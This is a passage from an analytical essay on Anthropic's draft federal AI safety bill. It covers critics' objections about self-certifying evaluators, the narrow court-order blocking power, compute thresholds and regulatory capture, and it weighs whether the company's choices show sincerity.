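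Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to LawAI, Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support the bill. Anthropic's warning thus helped produce a stricter proposal than the company's own.

Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Banning fees that depend on an audit's result wouldn't prevent this, because the developer would still decide whom to hire next time.

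Hashim's other main complaint was that a judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order to block the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make blocking one harder than it is now. Hashim did consider the bill's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

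The requirement of imminent danger in Anthropic's draft is hard to reconcile with the company's precautions over its own models. Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 because nobody could rule out that it was dangerous, but the draft would not have let the government block a model for that reason alone.

Anthropic can answer that a state should need better evidence to ban someone else's product than a company needs to restrict its own. The June directive shows what can go wrong when officials don't have to prove anything. But a court hearing on every block could take weeks, and a model that helps attackers may do damage in days. The temporary power that Conner prefers, which courts could review, would deal with both problems better than the draft did.

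A company can benefit from regulation by shutting out rivals or by weakening the rules that bind it. The table compares the draft with both kinds of capture.

| | To shut out rivals | To weaken oversight | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to release a model | Costly licence | None | None |
| Evaluators | Few, expensive and officially approved | Chosen by the developer under loose standards | Register and certify themselves; developers may pay them |
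| Models covered | Small developers' models too | As few as possible | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
| Power to block | Broad, with experienced lobbyists at an advantage | Narrow and slow | Court order, for imminent danger only |
| State laws | Overridden if they exempt small firms | Overridden if they are strict | Overrides those aimed at frontier AI |

Most rows fit the second kind of capture better than the kind Sacks alleged, but the size threshold is the exception. Sacks argued that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models take about 10²⁷ calculations to train, a hundred times the proposed cutoff of 10²⁵. SB 53 sets its cutoff at 10²⁶.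 A startup that trains with 10²⁴ calculations today and triples the amount every year would pass Anthropic's proposed cutoff in just over two years.

Sacks is right that a fixed threshold will catch more companies as computing gets cheaper, and Anthropic could address this by adding a revenue floor or raising the threshold over time. But how much the threshold would hurt startups depends on the cost of compliance. If audits become as cheap and undemanding as Bullock fears, they are unlikely to be a serious barrier to startups.

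Hashim quotes another explanation from Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was less afraid of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone than of one that might enforce them against Anthropic. That fits the timing, since the company had spent the year fighting one department and obeying another. The draft would then be self-defence, though it would affect the public in the same way as capture that weakens oversight.

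Anthropic's account of the draft changed. After the leak, a spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Within days, its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for draft language, that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, and that he had not read the text (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). Overeager drafting could explain the broad wording on state laws. It explains less well why the draft made blocking a model so difficult, because that part took some care to write.

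### Slowing the whole industry

In September, Amodei (2026) had proposed a different kind of rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, and acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators with employee-like access. It would also set limits on the pace of AI progress, including one to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

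Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to Amodei designing the remedy. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown does help whoever is ahead. If a rival needs three months to match Anthropic's best model and everyone works at half speed, the rival will need six, and Anthropic can sell the better product for twice as long.

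The advantage disappears if some competitors don't slow down. Chinese developers of open-weight models were only months behind, so Anthropic could lose its lead if a slowdown bound only American companies. Amodei's plan also called for coordination with China, which would make the slowdown both safer and more profitable for the leader. Like the limits on distillation, the proposal fits both motives, so it isn't evidence of which one matters more to him.

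Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks answered that the companies should slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted to discipline developers through product liability, which lets injured people sue the maker, rather than through an approval regime. An advantage of liability is that no incumbent gets to draft the terms of a licence. But it works poorly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and so has too little reason to prevent it. Amodei did take one step alone, by committing Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did.

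### Whether losses show sincerity

The losses that Anthropic's defenders often attribute to its principles are evidence of sincerity only if the company chose them. The June directive took Anthropic's best models off the market for more than two weeks, but the company objected and complied because it had to. The Pentagon dispute is better evidence, because Anthropic could probably have kept the contract by accepting all lawful uses. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own agreement to supply classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

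How informative Anthropic's first refusal is depends on the loss it expected. Losing the contract alone would have meant losing $200 million, which a company of its size can survive, but it was risking far more if it also foresaw a designation that might frighten off defence contractors and other large customers. Its behaviour after the designation is therefore more informative, because by then it knew what it could lose and still kept both limits.

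A sceptic could reply that defying the government also benefits a company, and Amodei supplies the best evidence for this. In his November essay he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. Amodei offers this as proof that good conduct spreads through the industry, but it also means that Anthropic benefits from having stood up to the Pentagon if researchers join because of it.

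This weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it. Suppose an observer initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or merely calculating. Suppose also that a sincere company would refuse the Pentagon's terms 90% of the time, and a calculating one 30% of the time. Seeing the refusal should then raise the observer's confidence in sincerity from 50% to 75% (0.9 ÷ 1.2). If a calculating company would instead refuse 60% of the time, because refusing wins the admiration of recruits and customers, confidence should rise only to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5).

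An assessment of Anthropic's sincerity should also consider the times it declined to act against its own interests. Its draft bill asked Congress for neither licensed evaluators nor a usable blocking power. Requesting them would have exposed the company to rules it might one day regret. A calculating company would have been more likely than a sincere one to write such a bill, though a sincere company that distrusted this particular government might have done the same. The draft therefore somewhat weakens the evidence of sincerity from the Pentagon refusal.
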